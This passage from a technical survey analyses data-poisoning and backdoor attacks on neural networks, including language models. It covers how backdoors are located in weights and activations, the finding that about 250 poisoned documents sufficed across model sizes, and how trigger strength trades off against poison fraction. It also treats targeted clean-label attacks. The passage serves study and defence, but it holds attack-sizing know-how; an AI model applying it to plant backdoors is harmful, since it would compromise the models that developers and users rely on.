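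Linearity is the claim that the trigger moves inputs across a flat boundary into a region where the model gives the target label. Peinemann and colleagues summarise it as saying that once a network has learned the backdoor almost perfectly, it carries the backdoor out with an affine map, which is a weighted sum plus a constant. If so, the backdoor hardly depends on the network's ability to compute complicated functions.

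Neither property holds for every attack. Zhang and colleagues report that for some attacks the gradients approached a right angle only after the network had learned both tasks. Patch attacks also became less orthogonal when the poisoning depended on the image's label. This is expected, because the network then has to recognise the picture as well as the patch, so the two tasks share more features. They assume the attacker fully controls training, so not all of their results carry over to attacks that only poison the data.

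### Quiet neurons

Early work on locating backdoors looked at individual neurons. Fine-Pruning, a defence from 2018, assumes that a backdoor uses neurons that are inactive on clean inputs. For example, suppose a neuron outputs max(0, 5t − 4), where t is the brightness of a corner pixel. It outputs 0 whenever t is at most 0.8, and 1 when t is 1. If the pixel never exceeds 0.8 in clean images, the neuron can push images with a brighter pixel towards the target label without affecting any clean image, even though the pixel's brightness varies in clean data. A linear model can't do this with one weight on the pixel.

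Qiu and colleagues describe an attack that modifies parameters directly: the attacker picks sensitive neurons, designs a trigger that activates them strongly and then fine-tunes the model. In a data attack, the attacker doesn't pick the neurons, and training may spread the trigger's effect over many of them. If 100 neurons each change by 0.1 in a consistent pattern, the combined change has length 1, yet each neuron's change could be too small to distinguish from its normal variation. Qiu and colleagues also note that fine-pruning may lower clean accuracy, which suggests that the neurons it removes aren't always inactive on clean inputs.

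### The smallest change that works

Directions are easier to handle mathematically than neurons. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, calculate the smallest change to one layer's weights that alters the outputs for chosen inputs and preserves them for all others. Their formula covers any number of inputs, but one triggered input is enough to show how it works. Let z be the vector that enters the layer for this input, and let d be the change the layer must make to its output. Split z into a part that combinations of the clean inputs' vectors can reproduce and a remainder r. If r is not zero, the smallest change to the weight matrix is

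ΔW = d rᵀ / ‖r‖²

Every clean vector is perpendicular to r, so ΔW has no effect on clean vectors. The size of the change is ‖d‖/‖r‖. With ‖d‖ = 2, the size is 0.4 if ‖r‖ = 5 and 20 if ‖r‖ = 0.1. So if earlier layers have made a trigger very different from clean inputs, this layer needs only a small change.

In the two-input model, the triggered point is (−1, α) and clean points lie along (1, 0), so r = (0, α). The score has to rise from −1 to +1, so d = 2 and the smallest change is (0, 2/α). Training without regularisation produced exactly this shift. The remainder r plays the same role as in Granziol and Flynn's formula for the trigger weight, where it was the part of the trigger that other inputs couldn't predict.

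The matrix d rᵀ has rank 1, so it depends on only one direction in the layer's input and changes the output along only one direction. Evans and Tanner prove that, in general, the rank of the smallest change is at most the number of inputs whose outputs it alters. If a trigger adds the same remainder to every input and the layer must always respond with the same d, one rank-1 change is enough for all of them.

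Their exact formula applies to one layer and assumes that later layers can be inverted near the values in question. They also give a lower bound without these restrictions. If a model's current answer scores higher than the alternative by a margin γ, and its outputs change with the parameters at a rate of at most L, then any parameter change that reverses the answer has a length of at least γ/(√2 L). With γ = 3 and L = 10, the minimum length is about 0.21.

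These results describe the smallest change that would work, which gradient descent may not find. Evans and Tanner apply them to backdoors that stay inactive until the model is compressed, which is a different attack from data poisoning. The results still suggest a measurement for an analyst with paired runs, who can subtract a layer's weights in one run from the same layer's weights in the other and compute the singular values of the difference. These values give the size of the difference along each of its main directions. A low-rank backdoor should produce a few values that stand out from those in a control pair with harmless replacement data. If none stand out, the backdoor may be spread over many directions or hidden by the ordinary divergence between runs.

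### Directions and features in transformers

*Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) looks for a trigger direction in a network's activations, the values that pass between its layers. The study takes pairs of images with and without the trigger, records their activations at a given layer and averages the differences. It then tests this direction by changing the activations as the network runs and by permanently editing the weights. These changes lower the attack success rate, which shows that the network uses the direction rather than merely containing it. Because the method requires a known trigger, the paper doesn't offer it as a defence.

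An unpoisoned network would also have such a direction, since any visible sticker changes the activations. The poison may add only the link from that direction to the target label, in a later layer. An analyst should therefore compute the direction in the clean partner model too. The difference between the two models reveals more about the parameter shift than either direction alone.

For language models, *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a backdoor that makes the model switch to another language. It uses sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction d_j and strength h_j. It first finds features that are active with the trigger and inactive in control prompts. It then removes a set S of them and puts the rebuilt activation back into the model:

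x̂ = b + Σ h_j d_j, summed over the features not in S

Here b is a constant vector. If the model now switches language less often on triggered prompts, the backdoor depends on those features. The autoencoder rebuilds the activation imperfectly, which may break the backdoor by itself. The study therefore counts a drop only if the model still switches at least half the time when the autoencoder uses all of its features to rebuild the activation.

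The opposite test adds a feature's direction to prompts without the trigger. If the model switches language, the feature is sufficient to produce the behaviour. For attention layers, the study reshapes the direction to show how much of it belongs to each attention head, a unit that moves information between words. This locates the feature by layer and head.

The two tests can disagree. If two features carry the same signal, removing one may have no effect, even though either alone is sufficient. A feature that means "write in German" could also pass the sufficiency test in a model without a backdoor, because the model uses it for ordinary German prompts. Repeating the test in an unpoisoned model would separate such features from ones the poison created.

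Even reliably locating a backdoor in the activations doesn't show which weights changed. Suppose a two-layer model multiplies the trigger by a and then by b, and both weights are 0 after clean training and 1 after poisoned training. Copying either weight alone into the clean model produces no backdoor because the other weight is still 0, so a search that transplants one layer at a time would miss it.

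### Observations that would separate the explanations

For linear models, several of these accounts reduce to nearly the same condition. The gradient of a linear score with respect to the weights is the input, so a trigger perpendicular to the clean subspace is also perpendicular to every clean gradient, and the remainder r is the whole trigger. The accounts differ when something like the trigger occurs in clean data.

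An analyst could test this by comparing how the poisoned model and its clean partner classify clean photographs that already contain hats. If the poisoned model calls more of them cats, its overall accuracy stays high because hats are rare. If it classifies them as well as its partner does but still responds to the pasted hats, it has used spare capacity to learn something more specific, such as the look of a computer-generated hat. Training a larger model on the same data would be a further check. The extra capacity should reduce errors on real hats if the pasted ones look different, but it can't help if they look the same.

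To test whether orthogonality protects a backdoor, researchers need to compare gradient angles across attacks. If it does, attacks with angles closer to 90° should survive longer when training continues on clean data, even among attacks with the same initial success rate. Researchers should also record how far the parameters move, since a backdoor can persist just because the model already fits the clean data and barely changes.

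## Estimating how much poison and how strong a trigger it takes

If a backdoor requires poisoning a certain fraction of the training data, an attacker has to supply more poisoned examples as training sets grow. If it requires only a certain number of poisoned examples, larger training sets make the attack easier because they offer more places to insert them. An analyst therefore needs to know whether the fraction or the number matters, and how that changes with the strength of the trigger.

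### Fraction or count

The 250-document experiment mentioned earlier separates the two. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a computing budget, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that much text. For each of the eight combinations, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they ran each setup with three random seeds.

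Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the researchers gave it 300 prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is high for text that a language model predicts poorly. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack.

The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. The backdoor also took effect after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents, and these numbers were closest in the runs with 500.

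The required number of poisoned documents lies between 100 and 250 at every size tested, so it grew by at most a factor of 2.5 while the training text grew by a factor of 22. If the attack needed a fixed fraction of the training text, the number would also have grown by a factor of 22. The results don't rule out slow growth, such as from 110 documents to 240.

Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution of the poison. The extra runs with the two smaller sizes help to rule this out, because they varied the amount of training text by a factor of four without changing the model's size. If the attack needed a fixed fraction of the training data, the runs with the most text would have required four times as many poisoned documents as those with the least, but 250 were enough in all of them.

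### How the poison is arranged

To vary other factors using less compute, Souly and colleagues resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia from a checkpoint halfway through. They used a different backdoor, in which a trigger of three Latin-sounding words makes the model switch from English to German. Across runs of 300 training steps, they varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, whatever the share.

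In another test, three Pythia checkpoints were trained at the same learning rate on batches that consisted entirely of poison. The latest checkpoint had already seen four times as much clean text as the earliest, but each had a high attack success rate after four batches. Four batches of 1,024 examples make 4,096 poisoned examples, many more than the 250 documents in the main experiment. The figure of 250 is therefore a result for one attack and not a general constant, but the experiments differed in behaviour, trigger and arrangement, so comparing them doesn't show which of these mattered.

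The model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when they made up 50% of each poisoned batch than when they made up 10%. At 50%, 1,024 poisoned examples fit in two batches, whereas at 10% they take ten batches. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned data, but they leave this for further study.

In plain gradient descent with small steps, the total parameter change from a set of examples hardly depends on how they are divided into batches. This simple account therefore doesn't fully explain the density effect. Perhaps the optimiser limits the size of each step, or the model's features have to change before further examples can build on them. The effect matters little when poison is rare. If an attacker scatters 250 poisoned documents through a large training set, nearly every one lands in a batch with no other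 poisoned documents.

The required count also depends on the training that follows the poisoning. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data for at least 1,700 steps, the attack success rate started near 100% for every arrangement and fell slowly, at different speeds. One arrangement lost its effect faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps. With only three arrangements to compare, they draw no conclusion about which kind lasts longest. Their pretraining backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning, so a count that is enough at the end of pretraining may not be enough for a finished product.

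### The same question in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that already refuses harmful requests, to comply with them when the trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and mixed in different numbers of poisoned ones, with five runs per setting. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, and a hundredfold increase in clean data made little difference. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-Turbo through OpenAI's public interface gave the same pattern.

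The make-up of the clean data limits how far this result generalizes. Most of it was ordinary instructions and answers, which have little to do with refusing harmful requests. For every poisoned example, the researchers added one harmful request without the trigger, followed by a refusal. The number of examples that most directly opposed the backdoor therefore grew with the amount of poison, not with the size of the dataset. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer kept the amount of poison fixed and added a hundred times as many refusals. The poison was also mixed in at random, so the result may not hold if it is all placed at the start or end of the training data.

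The pretraining experiments cover only two behaviours, producing gibberish and switching language, both easy to recognise in the output. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour, such as an agent taking a harmful action in a particular context, needs more poison. Their largest training set had 260 billion tokens, but developers now train large models on trillions, so applying their count of poisoned documents to those models is an extrapolation.

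### What opposes the poison

The two-input example shows when a constant count is plausible. Its penalty pulls the trigger weight towards zero, and clean data do the same if they vary along the trigger direction. Let s² be that variance, which was zero in the original example. The share of the desired response that the model reaches on the poisoned points, αw₂/(1 + w₁), is then

φα² / (φα² + λ + s²)

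With m poisoned examples among n in total, φ is m/n, and the same share is

mα² / (mα² + n(λ + s²))

If λ and s² stay the same while the dataset grows, the opposition n(λ + s²) grows in proportion to n, so the attacker needs to poison a constant fraction of the data. A constant number of poisoned examples is enough if n(λ + s²) stays the same, which happens when clean data don't vary along the trigger direction and the total penalty nλ doesn't grow with the dataset.

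The second condition depends on how the training software defines its objective. Many support vector machine programs minimize the summed loss times a constant C, plus ½‖w‖². Dividing this by Cn gives the averaged-loss objective used here, with λ = 1/(Cn), so nλ equals 1/C for a dataset of any size.

With 250 poisoned examples, α = 1 and C = 0.01, the share is 250/(250 + 100), or 71%, for any dataset size if s² = 0. If s² = 0.001, the share is 56% with 100,000 examples and only 2% with 10 million. Even slight variation in the clean data can therefore make a fixed number of poisoned examples ineffective once the dataset is large enough.

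This may explain the language-model results. An unusual trigger phrase rarely occurs in ordinary text, so training on clean documents barely changes the parameters that respond to it. Training also makes only one pass through the data, so each poisoned document contributes to the parameters once, whether the dataset contains a million clean documents or a billion. Souly and colleagues did not test this explanation. A test could use a trigger that is common in ordinary text. If the explanation is right, the number of poisoned documents required should then grow with the dataset.

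The earlier calculation with random clean pushes gives an intermediate answer. In that calculation, the poison stood out after about 1/φ² examples, so a dataset of n examples needs about √n poisoned ones. With 22 times as much text, the count would rise 4.7-fold, more than the 2.5-fold rise consistent with the experiments. Clean text therefore seems to push along the trigger direction less than the calculation assumed, although the larger models' ability to learn from fewer examples may also have kept the count down.

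### Lazy training and feature learning

So far the trigger's strength has stayed fixed. An attacker with less poison can also compensate with a stronger trigger. How much stronger it must be depends on whether the network's internal features change during training.

In the lazy regime, where the output stays nearly linear in the parameters, the gradients at the start of training act as a fixed set of features, and training only decides how much weight each one gets. Very wide networks can behave like this. With feature learning, the network can develop a new feature that responds to the trigger. Seddik and Seddik place modern networks in this second regime and compare the two with a model small enough to solve exactly:

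f(x) = w·x + (q/2)(u·x)² + c

This is a linear classifier with one extra unit. The unit measures how far the input extends along a direction u, squares the result and multiplies it by q/2. Setting q to zero gives the lazy case. For feature learning, Seddik and Seddik choose the u that responds most strongly to the trigger and fit q during training.

Both versions are trained by least squares on two bell-shaped classes. Let A be the trigger's strength in standard deviations of the clean data along the trigger direction. In the linear model, the trigger changes an input's score by about φA², with one factor of A from the weight and one from the input. The squared unit outputs about A² on a triggered input, and least squares gives it a weight proportional to φA², so the score changes in proportion to φA⁴.

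The unit detects the trigger and hardly affects clean inputs. If A is 16, the unit's squared response is about 256 for a triggered input and about 1 for a typical clean input. Because squaring removes the sign, subtracting the trigger from an input should have nearly the same effect as adding it when the squared unit dominates. Other networks may not have this property.

Seddik and Seddik define their poison fraction as a share of one class. The classes are equal in size, so φ is half of their figure. With that conversion, and in the limit of little poison and a strong trigger, the attack success rates are

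lazy: Φ(−S + [(1 + 2S²)/S] · φA²/(1 + φA²))

feature learning: Φ(−S + [(1 + 2S²)/S] · φA⁴/(2 + φA⁴))

Φ(z) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and S measures how well separated the classes are, so that Φ(S) is the clean accuracy. Both formulas assume that the trigger is unrelated to the difference between the classes. For S = 1.5, which gives a clean accuracy of 93%, an attack success rate of 90% requires the following strengths:

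| Poison fraction φ | Strength A, lazy | Strength A, feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 | 5 |
| 0.01% | 177 | 16 |
| 0.0001% | 1,773 | 50 |

In the lazy regime, the required trigger strength is proportional to φ^(−1/2), so an attacker using 100 times less poison needs a trigger 10 times as strong. With feature learning, it is proportional to φ^(−1/4), so the trigger only has to be 3.2 times as strong. An analyst who assumes a linear model can therefore greatly overestimate how conspicuous a trigger has to be. The success rate can't exceed Φ((1 + S²)/S), which is 98.5% here, in either regime, though feature learning reaches this ceiling with a weaker trigger. The ceiling exists because some inputs lie so far on the correct side of the decision boundary that even a very strong trigger doesn't change their predicted label.

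The main simplifying assumption is that u points in the best direction from the start. When Seddik and Seddik trained u together with the other parameters, its response to the trigger was between 60% and 95% of the maximum. At 60%, the trigger has to be about 1.7 times as strong, but the exponent stays at −1/4 for small φ.

The exponents were checked on synthetic data with the same class means and covariances as pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. The fitted slopes were close to −1/2 and −1/4. Backdooring a neural network also took a weaker trigger when the network learned its features than when they were frozen. But these tests used poison fractions between 0.5% and 18%, and the smallest of these is about 3,000 times the fraction in the 13-billion-parameter language model.

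Seddik and Seddik present their result as the theoretical counterpart of the near-constant count of poisoned examples found by Souly and colleagues. Their result makes dilution less of an obstacle, but it doesn't produce a constant count. At a fixed trigger strength, both formulas require a fixed fraction of poison, so a dataset 100 times as large needs 100 times as much. The model couldn't have produced a constant count, because it minimises the average loss over an infinitely large population, and that average doesn't depend on the number of poisoned examples, only on their fraction.

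With feature learning, the trigger would have to become 2.2 times as strong to keep the count constant while the text grows 22-fold. But the attackers used the same phrase in all 72 models. Larger models may represent the phrase more distinctly, or ordinary text may vary so little in the phrase's direction that A is very large from the start. The theory includes neither, because it keeps the representation of the input fixed and assumes that clean data vary at least somewhat in every direction.

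### Stronger triggers in training and at test time

The formulas above use the same trigger strength in training and at test time. Flynn and colleagues fixed the strength at test time and varied only the strength in training, since an attacker may choose training examples freely but be limited to a small sticker on a real sign. They found that attack success rises with training strength up to a peak, then declines.

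The two-input example behaves the same way. With φ = 5%, λ = 0.1 and a training strength of α, solving the two equations for the weights gives

trigger weight w₂ = 0.1α / (0.11 + 0.0525α²)

class weight w₁ = (0.09 + 0.0475α²) / (0.11 + 0.0525α²)

For small α, the trigger weight rises because the poisoned points push harder. For large α, the model can fit them with a small weight, since the weight gets multiplied by α, and the penalty favours a small weight. The trigger weight peaks at 0.66 near α = 1.45 and falls to 0.35 at α = 5. The next table shows the score of a triggered point of class −1, for which a positive value means that the backdoor works:

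| Training strength | Class weight | Trigger weight | Score, test strength 1.5 | Score, test strength same as in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.41 | −0.22 | −0.62 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.62 | +0.08 | −0.23 |
| 1.45 | 0.86 | 0.66 | +0.13 | +0.09 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.35 | −0.37 | +0.86 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.19 | −0.62 | +0.96 |

The last two columns resolve an apparent conflict in the literature. Wang and colleagues report that larger triggers make better attacks, but they used the same trigger strength in training and at test time. Doubling the brightness of a patch on CIFAR-10 images from 15 to 30 (on a scale of 0 to 255) raised their attack success rate from 87% to 99%. Seddik and Seddik also vary the training and test strengths together. Flynn and colleagues' peak appears only when the test trigger stays the same while the training trigger varies. Turner and colleagues' success rates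 rose with a stronger test pattern because a fixed trigger weight has more effect when the input contains more of the trigger.

Flynn and colleagues proved that the peak exists for regularised linear classifiers with squared loss and a broad group of other losses, including logistic loss, if the trigger is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the classes. They also observed it in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes, with 5% poison, a 2 × 2 pixel trigger and 25 runs per setting.

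For squared loss with many more examples than inputs, their formula gives a peak at a training strength of roughly √((λ + s²)/φ). In the two-input example this is √(0.1/0.05) = 1.41, close to the exact 1.45. With 100 times less poison, the peak is at about ten times that strength. A strong training trigger is therefore most likely to weaken the attack when the poisoned fraction is high. At very low fractions, an attacker may never reach the strength where this begins.

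Clean accuracy also rises with trigger strength. A poisoned point with a very weak trigger is practically a mislabelled clean point, so it lowers the class weight. With a strong trigger, the model can distinguish poisoned points from clean ones, and the class weight returns towards its unpoisoned value. In the example, the class weight rises from 0.83 to 0.90, compared with 0.905 without poison.

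A larger class weight improves accuracy only because the other weights contain noise. With unlimited data and a negligible trigger weight, shrinking the class weight would scale all the scores without changing any signs. With limited data, random errors in the other weights also affect the score, and they matter more when the class weight is smaller. Flynn and colleagues show that this noise grows with the number of inputs per training example. Their CIFAR-10 calculation used about 0.32 inputs per example, enough to make the effect visible. An analyst is therefore more likely to see a drop in clean accuracy when the training trigger is weak.

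### Directions that need a weaker trigger

The direction of a trigger matters as much as its size because s², the variance of clean data along the trigger, depends on that direction. In the two-input example without a penalty, reaching half of the desired response requires φα² = s², or α = s/√φ. At φ = 1%, the required strength is 10 if clean data have a standard deviation of 1 along the trigger and 0.1 if the standard deviation is 0.01.

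Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion for bell-shaped clean data without assuming a linear classifier. Among triggers of a given length, one pointing in the direction in which clean data vary least gives the lowest error on both clean and triggered inputs. They tested this with 100 points in two dimensions, 20% of them poisoned. The two classes were far apart horizontally, and the data varied least vertically. The error on triggered points was lowest when the trigger was vertical.

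They also calculate how long a trigger in the best direction has to be. If φ stays fixed, the required length grows as √(ln n). Going from 10,000 to 100 million examples doubles ln n, so the trigger has to be about 1.4 times as long. More data makes the attack harder at the same fraction because their definition of success requires the errors on clean and triggered inputs to both fall as fast as the error of an unpoisoned model. As that error shrinks, even a small overlap between clean and triggered inputs becomes too large. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, there is no overlap, and a trigger of any length in that direction succeeds with enough data.

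Seddik and Seddik contradict this in one sentence, where they say that triggers can be shorter in high-variance directions. Their formula implies the opposite, because it divides the trigger's length by the standard deviation of the clean data in that direction. Their experiments with image statistics used the direction of highest variance, which needs the longest trigger according to the formula. A direction with lower variance would have reduced the strengths they report.

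### When one poisoned example is enough

Peinemann and colleagues give conditions under which a single poisoned example is enough when φ approaches zero, the case that Wang and colleagues left open. Their attacker knows none of the clean examples but does know the size of the training set, the architecture, the learning algorithm, the regularisation constant C, a limit R on the length of clean inputs and a limit B on the size of the model's scores.

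To poison a linear classifier trained with hinge loss, the attacker picks a random direction and submits one example of length r in that direction, labelled +1. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to most inputs. Let τ be a bound on the cosine between the poisoned example and every clean one. The proof compares two contributions to the poisoned example's score.

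Suppose that training has finished and this score is still below 1. The example is short of its margin, so it contributes Cr² to its own score. Each of the n clean examples can subtract at most CrτR. The score is therefore at least Cr² − CnrτR. If r is large enough to make this greater than 1, the assumption contradicts itself, and the model must have fitted the example. Solving for r gives the condition in the theorem:

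r > ½(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

For large n, the right-hand side is about nτR, so the required length grows with the dataset. Suppose R = 1 and C = 1, and τ is set so that its bound holds for all clean examples with 95% probability. For 1,000 MNIST images, τ is about 0.14, and the poisoned example has to be about 145 times the maximum length allowed for a clean image. For the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, τ is about 0.09, and the factor is about 4,400. In theory, then, one poisoned example is enough only if it is extremely strong.

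The theorem allows for the worst case, in which all clean examples pull against the poison. Real examples pull in different directions and partly cancel. In Peinemann and colleagues' tests on seven datasets, a single poisoned example created a backdoor that worked on every test input. On three of the datasets, including CIFAR-10, the poisoned example was no longer than the longest clean example. However, the trigger at test time is a multiple of the poisoned example, and for CIFAR-10 it was about four times as long as the longest clean image. An attacker may be unable to supply such an input if the system accepts only pixel values in the normal range. The researchers did not examine whether a filter would detect the poisoned example.

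If clean data don't use the chosen direction, no clean example can subtract anything, and r only has to exceed 1/√C, whatever the size of the dataset. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore constant, as in the two-input example. If the developer instead keeps λ fixed on an averaged loss, the threshold 1/√C becomes √(λn). With one poisoned example, φ is 1/n, so the required length is √(λ/φ), which has the same exponent of −1/2 in φ as the lazy regime.

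Peinemann and colleagues extend the result to networks whose neurons replace negative values with zero. The proof assumes very wide layers and weights that stay close to their random starting values, so it mainly describes lazy training. It also assumes the neurons have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the output. The attacker uses this scaling to strengthen the trigger at test time, and must also know how quickly the output changes near the poisoned example. The proof therefore doesn't establish that one ordinary document could plant a backdoor in a language model.

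### Reading the three quantities together

Suppose a developer trains on a trillion tokens and a filter guarantees that at most 0.001% of them are poisoned. That still allows about 6,000 poisoned documents of the average length used by Souly and colleagues, 24 times as many as were enough to install a backdoor in their experiments. A limit on the number of poisoned documents would be more informative here, although it would have to be based on attacks with a similar behaviour, trigger and training stage. For a small classifier whose clean inputs vary strongly along the suspected trigger direction, the poisoned fraction is the better guide.

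| Known quantity | What an analyst can infer | What an analyst can't infer |
|---|---|---|
| Poison fraction φ | The weight of the poison in the training objective; for a linear model, a rough success rate if the trigger strength, the penalty and the clean variance are also known | That a very small fraction is harmless |
| Poison count | Whether the attack is comparable in size to a published one with the same behaviour, kind of trigger and training stage | A safe number for other attacks, since the requirement ranges from one example to thousands |
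| Poisoned examples per batch | Whether the count overstates the effect because many examples share a step | How many steps a new attack needs |
| Trigger strength in training | Whether the model can easily tell poisoned examples from mislabelled clean ones | The success rate at a different test strength |
| Trigger strength at test time | Whether the backdoor changes the answer, if the trained model's response to the trigger is known | How much poison was in the training set |
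| Clean variance along the trigger | Whether clean data will oppose the poison, and so whether the fraction or the count is the better guide | Whether training will find the backdoor, especially if the poison is correctly labelled |

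## Comparing the shift with other kinds of data poisoning

Some data poisoning attacks aim to plant a backdoor, while others aim to make the model less accurate on all inputs or wrong on a single chosen input. For each kind of attack, an analyst needs to know what the attacker changes in the data, what the attacker optimises, how the parameters shift and how the model performs on clean test data.

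Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem with two levels. The inner level is ordinary training, which finds the parameters w* with the lowest loss on the clean and poisoned data together. At the outer level, the attacker chooses the poison according to what w* should do:

| Attack | What the attacker wants from w* |
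|---|---|
| Lower overall accuracy | A high loss on clean validation data |
| Chosen inputs, no trigger | A low loss on clean validation data, and the attacker's label on the chosen inputs |
| Backdoor | A low loss on clean validation data, and the attacker's label on inputs with the trigger |

The last two rows differ only in whether the attacker alters the input at test time. Many backdoor attackers skip the optimisation and simply pick a trigger, as Gu and colleagues did.

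### Lowering overall accuracy

The simplest way to lower accuracy is to flip labels at random. The attacker leaves the inputs alone and optimises nothing. Suppose the attacker in the two-input example flips 5% of the labels instead of adding a trigger. A flipped point has y w·x = −w₁, whichever class it comes from, so the objective is

F = 0.95 · ½(1 − w₁)² + 0.05 · ½(1 + w₁)² + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²)

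Setting the slopes to zero gives w₁ = (0.95 − 0.05)/(1 + λ) and w₂ = 0. At λ = 0.05 the weights are (0.857, 0), compared with (0.950, 0) without poison and (0.902, 0.951) with the backdoor. The flipped labels contradict clean labels on identical inputs, so they only shrink the class weight. Backdoor poison mostly raises the trigger weight. Its shift is ten times as long as the one from flipped labels (0.952 against 0.093) but lowers the class weight by only half as much.

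All three models still classify every clean point correctly, and label flipping would not change that until it reached half of the data. In practice, other inputs add noise to the scores. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 (an invented figure), the results are:

| Training data | Weights | Clean accuracy | Triggered points of class −1 classified as +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | (0.950, 0) | 97.1% | 3% |
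| 5% of labels flipped | (0.857, 0) | 95.7% | 4% |
| 5% backdoor poison | (0.902, 0.951) | 96.4% | 54% |

An attacker can do much more damage by designing the poison. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked linear classifiers that told two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. They flipped the label of one training image, then changed its pixels step by step to raise the hinge loss on 500 validation images. At every step they had to predict how the trained model would respond to a slightly different image. For a smooth loss, the argument that gave dw/dβ also answers this, with the poisoned input x changing instead of β:

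dw*/dx = −H⁻¹ φ ∂(∇L_poison)/∂x

The attacker multiplies this by the gradient of the validation loss to find which pixels to change. The hinge loss has a kink, so Biggio and colleagues derived a version that holds as long as the same training examples stay on the margin.

In the runs Biggio and colleagues show, adding a single poisoned image to 100 clean training images raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the label without changing the pixels raised it much less. The small training set may be one reason the poisoned image had such a large effect. A hundred images of 784 pixels leave at least 684 directions in which the training loss has no curvature, and test images probably vary along some of them. The attacker also knew all of the training data, which they describe as generally unrealistic.

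Deep networks seem harder to damage this way. The survey by Cinà and colleagues reports that clean-label attacks on a deep network's overall accuracy assume control of a large share of the training set, and that it is unclear whether they would work in practice. Testing the model on clean data reveals a successful attack of this kind. The survey includes an exception called "sponge" poisoning, which slows down a model's predictions instead of making them wrong.

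### One chosen example

In a targeted attack, the attacker picks one test input, such as a photograph of a particular piece of luggage, and wants the model to misclassify it without altering the input itself. The simplest method is to add that photograph to the training set with the wrong label. If people check the labels, the attacker needs images that look correctly labelled but have the same effect on the parameters.

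Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, used feature collision. Let g(x) be the values in the network's second-to-last layer for an image x. The attacker takes a target t and an ordinary image b from the class the target should end up in, then looks for the x that minimises

‖g(x) − g(t)‖² + κ‖x − b‖²

The second term keeps x looking like b, so a person gives it b's label. The first term makes the network treat x almost like the target. If training then moves the decision boundary to put x in b's class, the target is likely to end up in that class too.

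They tested this on a network that had already learned its features from ImageNet, retraining only the last layer to separate dogs from fish. In 1,099 trials, each with a different target, one poisoned image among 1,801 training images was enough every time. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. The weight vector of the last layer turned by 23° on average, which is a lot for so little damage. The layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, so there were directions in which it could move without affecting how it classified them. The poisoned image and the target shared such a direction, much as triggered inputs do in a backdoor attack. (This measurement, too, needs paired runs with the same starting weights.)

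When Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a small network on CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image failed. The last layer hardly turned, and the earlier layers learned to separate the poisoned image from the target, so the network no longer represented the two similarly. Fifty poisoned images, each blended with a faint copy of the target, worked about 60% of the time on one pair of classes. The last layer still turned by only fractions of a degree, and the earlier layers moved the target into the wrong class. An analyst who compared only the last layers of a clean and a poisoned model would have found the attack on a network where only the last layer was retrained, but missed this one. The network here started from trained weights and used a very low learning rate, which may also have limited how far the last layer turned.

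### Matching the gradient

Feature collision relies on features that stay nearly fixed. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, dropped that assumption by working with gradients of the whole network. Let g_target be the gradient of the loss on the target with the attacker's label, and let g_poison be the sum of the gradients on the poisoned images with their correct labels. Holding the parameters of a trained clean network fixed, the attacker makes small changes to the poisoned images to minimise

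1 − (g_target · g_poison) / (‖g_target‖ ‖g_poison‖)

This is one minus the cosine of the angle between the gradients. When it is zero, a training step on the poisoned images moves the parameters in the same direction as a step on the mislabelled target would.

The cosine ignores the size of the step, so an attack can fail even when the gradients partly agree. In the two-input example, let the target be (−1, 1), a class −1 point, and let the attacker add correctly labelled class +1 points of the form (1, a). The cosine is (a − 1)/√(2(1 + a²)), which is positive only if a is above 1 and equals 0.45 at a = 3. But if such points make up 5% of the data, the weights at λ = 0.05 are (0.950, 0.015), and the target's score is −0.935. The attack fails because the model already fits the class +1 points, so their gradients are small. Geiping and colleagues prove that training lowers the loss on the target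 if the whole training gradient stays aligned with g_target and the steps are small enough. The permitted step size shrinks as the training gradient does, so the proof doesn't guarantee success either.

The method worked well in deep networks. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and no pixel changed by more than 16 on the scale of 0 to 255, newly trained ResNet-18 networks gave the target the attacker's label 90% of the time. On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 80% of the time with 0.05% of the images poisoned and pixel changes of at most 8. Geiping and colleagues also tracked the cosine during training. In a clean network, the average batch soon pushed against the attacker's label for the target, while in the poisoned network it kept pushing slightly towards that label.

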